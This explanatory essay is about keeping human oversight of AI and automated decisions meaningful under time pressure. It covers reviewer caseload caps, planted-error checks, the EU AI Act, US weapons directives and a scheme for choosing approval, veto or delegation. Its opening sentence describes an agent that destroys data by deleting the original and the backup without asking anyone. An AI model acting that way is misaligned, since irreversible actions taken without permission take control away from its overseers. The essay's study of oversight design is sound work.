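Sorting actions into reversible and irreversible ones is difficult because the rule has to account for what earlier actions have already removed. Deleting either the original data or its backup is harmless while the other exists, but an agent that treats both deletions as reversible can destroy the data without asking anyone.

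Where every case needs a person, an organisation can cap how many each reviewer approves. If a proper review takes 30 minutes and reviewers should be busy no more than 70% of an eight-hour shift, the cap is

8 hours × 0.7 / 0.5 hours ≈ 11 cases a day.

Reviewing 1,000 targets in a day would then take about 90 reviewers working in parallel. An army with only 20 such reviewers could review about 220 targets a day.

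A cap also needs a rule for cases that exceed it. Holding them is sensible for strikes on buildings, which don't move, but it is dangerous for reactor faults. Without such a rule, managers under pressure will probably raise the cap or ask for quicker reviews.

### Better decisions in the same time

Reviewers can also use their time better if they form a view before they see the machine's recommendation. Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested this in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). They asked 199 people to choose ingredients that would reduce the carbohydrates in a meal, with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. People followed wrong advice less often when they had to decide first, wait for the advice or ask for it than when they were shown it with an explanation. They also liked these designs less, so an organisation that chooses software by user ratings might reject the version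 that best protects users from following wrong advice.

The experiment had no serious stakes or deadline. Deciding first takes time, and a reviewer with 15 seconds per case may not have enough.

Another approach is to show reviewers the evidence against a recommendation. The War on the Rocks article proposes using AI as a "live red team" that keeps testing proposed targets against legal, ethical and strategic criteria. The AI could also bring up relevant precedents or warn that a strike would offend an ally. The article argues that this could improve oversight while keeping up with the faster pace.

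The article distinguishes between whether an army could lawfully strike and whether it should. Its example is a commander responsible for many deaths who is taking part in secret ceasefire talks and is about to leave a known location. A lawful strike could destroy the talks. The author doubts that an algorithm can settle such a choice, and wants allied governments, before they fully integrate these systems, to agree on which judgements to leave to people.

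This proposal has not been tested. The author concedes that questioning a machine's reasoning can use up the time the machine saved, and that software may decide which options a commander sees. A red team using the same outdated database would also fail to identify the school. A useful trial would plant known errors in a set of targets and compare how many errors reviewers catch in the same amount of time with and without the red team's objections.

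Planted errors can also show whether daily reviews still catch mistakes. Mitchell and colleagues call them canaries, and suggest that a reviewer who misses them should take a break, change tasks or retrain. Airports similarly project images of fake weapons into X-ray scans of bags. Judging one person takes many planted errors, though. A reviewer who catches 10 out of 20 might have a true detection rate anywhere from about 27% to 73%. If one case in 100 is planted and the reviewer sees 80 cases a day, collecting those 20 results takes five working weeks.

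Mitchell and colleagues also propose ways to counter the loss of attention and skill, including enforced breaks, rotation between tasks, and regular practice at doing the work without AI. They would also remove targets that reward a high volume of approvals, and keep people from approving work they benefit from. Breaks have the best support, since rest largely restored the performance of Mackworth's watchers. Practice has a strong rationale, but Mitchell and colleagues report no trial showing how much a supervisor of AI agents needs.

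They mark two of their ideas as new. One is to track whether reviewers ask for more information when the stakes rise. The other is to check whether an agent's writing becomes more confident or easier to skim as its user tires. They warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that managers might use the data to judge employees. Reviewers could also learn to score well by opening documents they don't read.

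| Remedy | Evidence so far | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Decide before seeing the advice | Experiment with low stakes | Slower reviews that users dislike |
| Plant errors | Routine use at airports; proposed for AI agents | Many cases needed to judge one person |
| Take breaks | Experiments on keeping watch | More staff |
| Cap approvals | Follows from queueing theory and review times | More staff or fewer decisions |
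| Use AI to argue against a target | Proposal only | Time to read the objections |
| Track requests for evidence | Proposal only | Surveillance, and reviewers who game the measure |

Gaube and colleagues would give some of the oversight work to people with longer deadlines. Their framework has three layers. In real-time oversight, someone corrects a single output, as when a radiologist fixes an AI-generated report. In systemic oversight, developers or safety officers review many outputs over days or weeks and may retrain the system. Compliance oversight enforces laws and contracts.

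Under the framework, overseers need authority, skill, the right information and an action they can carry out in the time available. Gaube and colleagues acknowledge that real-time oversight may be infeasible for systems of many interacting agents, which might also need guardrails built in before deployment.

Gaube and colleagues applied a template based on the framework to hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, they found that two overseers might each leave responsibility to the other. The template can therefore help people find gaps in the design of oversight, but they did not test whether organisations that use it have fewer accidents.

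### What the rules require

None of the main rules on human control of AI sets a minimum time for a decision or a maximum caseload for the person making it.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act comes closest to addressing the problem. It requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, including being able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it. For some uses of remote biometric identification, such as matching faces to a database, at least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though each could do so in ten seconds. A separate article requires organisations that use high-risk systems to give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A court might decide that an impossible caseload breaks this rule, but the Act doesn't set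 a maximum caseload.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), a new law postponed them to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others. The Act excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so it would not cover a system like Maven in that role.

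The January 2023 version of US Defense Department Directive 3000.09 requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not specify how much time or what information this requires. An autonomous weapon must finish an engagement within the period and area its operators intended, or else stop or get further input from them. Many new autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials before development and again before use. Some defences against sudden or massed attacks on bases and ships are exempt from this review if operators supervise them. The directive does not apply to cyber weapons, and its main requirements concern weapons, not software that recommends targets.

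A United Nations group of government experts has been discussing autonomous weapons in Geneva and is due to report to a conference in November 2026. There is still no treaty, but drafts have included limits on the types of target a weapon may attack and on where, for how long and at what scale it may operate. Such limits would help people foresee what they are delegating, but would not give a reviewer more time to decide.

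Regulators set such limits in other fields. US law allows a laboratory worker to examine at most 100 cervical smear slides in 24 hours, spread over at least eight hours, or just under five minutes per slide at the fastest permitted pace. EU aviation rules normally limit airport screeners to 20 minutes of continuous image review. Nuclear regulators' thirty-minute rule sets a minimum time for operators. These tasks are more uniform than approving strikes or supervising AI agents, so a single number would suit the newer tasks badly. A law could instead require each organisation to measure how long a sound review takes, publish a cap based on that measurement, and record when it exceeds the cap.

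### When the other side does not pause

A common objection to all these remedies is that whoever pauses will lose to someone who doesn't. How far this is true depends on what sets the deadline.

The objection that pausing gives competitors an advantage doesn't apply to chemical reactions, and organisations can extend deadlines they set themselves. Traders compete, but an exchange can pause them all at once. Pausing then puts an exchange at a disadvantage only to other exchanges that stay open, which is why the US circuit breakers halt trading in shares, options and futures together.

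The objection is strongest in war and computer security, where no authority can pause both sides. The Cipher Brief article raises this objection but also argues that if reviewers can't verify a decision, an organisation should slow or narrow the system until they can, or admit that the decision is effectively autonomous and design controls accordingly. The article separates actions that people can reverse from those they can't, which offers a way to avoid some of the loss.

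Software can take a reversible action that holds the situation while a person decides. The security reviewer in the earlier example received eight alerts an hour and took half an hour on average to finish each one, too slow for an intruder who spreads in ten minutes. Suppose software instead disconnects each suspect computer within a second and the reviewer decides whether to reconnect it. The intruder can no longer use the network to spread from that computer, and the reviewer still has half an hour. The average number of computers offline is

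8 per hour × 0.5 hours = 4.

A company can usually manage without four laptops, but a hospital might not be able to disconnect the computers that run its intensive care unit. It would need to exempt them from the rule or keep spares. An attacker could also set off false alarms to shut down a network, so the software needs a limit on how many machines it can disconnect before a person steps in.

There is often no such holding action against a missile, so automatic fire may be the only defence that works in time. This is a reason to delegate that one decision under strict conditions, but it doesn't justify rushing the choice of which buildings to attack next week.

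### Choosing between approval, veto and delegation

An organisation can choose a mode of control by comparing the time available with the time people need to decide, and by considering whether they can undo the action and how precisely they can state beforehand when the machine should act.

1. Measure the time needed from slow cases, not the average, and include any wait in a queue.
2. If people have enough time and a wrong action would do serious, lasting harm, require human approval.
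3. If a late action would be worse than a wrong one, but people have time to notice and cancel it, let the machine act after a countdown that they can veto.
4. If people don't have time even for a veto, delegate only where they can state and test the conditions, and where they can either undo a wrong action or accept its cost. Set a limit that stops the machine if it acts too often.
5. If no mode passes, change the operation.

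The hypothetical reactor needs all three modes. A slow night crew takes nine minutes to start the backup pump but has only eight, so human approval would sometimes come too late. Starting the pump unnecessarily does little harm, and engineers can define the trigger precisely as low flow for five seconds, so they should delegate this decision to an automatic system.

If the backup pump also fails, the last resort is a chemical that stops the reaction, which saves the reactor but ruins the batch. The reactor warms from 80°C by 4 degrees a minute, so it passes 92°C after three minutes and reaches its limit of 120°C after ten. If the chemical takes one minute to work, the software could start a countdown at 92°C and, unless the crew cancels, add the chemical five minutes later, at 112°C, with a minute to spare. Even a slow crew that needs four minutes to notice the countdown, check whether the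 temperature is really rising and cancel would have time to do so, whereas the original 20-second countdown was too short.

The company sets the only deadline for restarting the reactor afterwards. A wrong restart could cause an explosion, and nobody can list every fault that might remain. The restart therefore needs human approval, even if an inspection takes all day and software could restart the plant in a minute.

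The same comparison gives different answers elsewhere. The times below are illustrative.

| Decision | Time available | Time needed | Can people undo it? | Can they state the conditions? | Mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start a backup pump | 8 min | Up to 9 min | Yes | Yes | Delegation |
| Add the chemical | 5-min countdown | 4 min | No, but the loss is acceptable | Yes | Veto |
| Restart the reactor | Days | Hours | No | No | Approval |
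| Stop a faulty trading program | 3 min | 10 min | Mostly | Yes, as a loss cap | Delegation |
| Disconnect a suspect laptop | 10 min | 30 min on average, with the queue | Yes | Fairly well | Delegation, then review |
| Strike a fixed building | A week | Half an hour or more | No | No | Approval |
| Fire at an unidentified aircraft near an airport | 3 min | 5 min | No | No | None |

In the last case, which resembles that of the *Vincennes*, none of the modes passes. The ship's commander has to act earlier, by staying far enough from the airport to have more than five minutes to decide after an aircraft takes off. If the mission requires the ship to be closer, whoever orders it there should decide whether to accept the risk of shooting at the wrong aircraft or missing an attack while there is still time to refuse.
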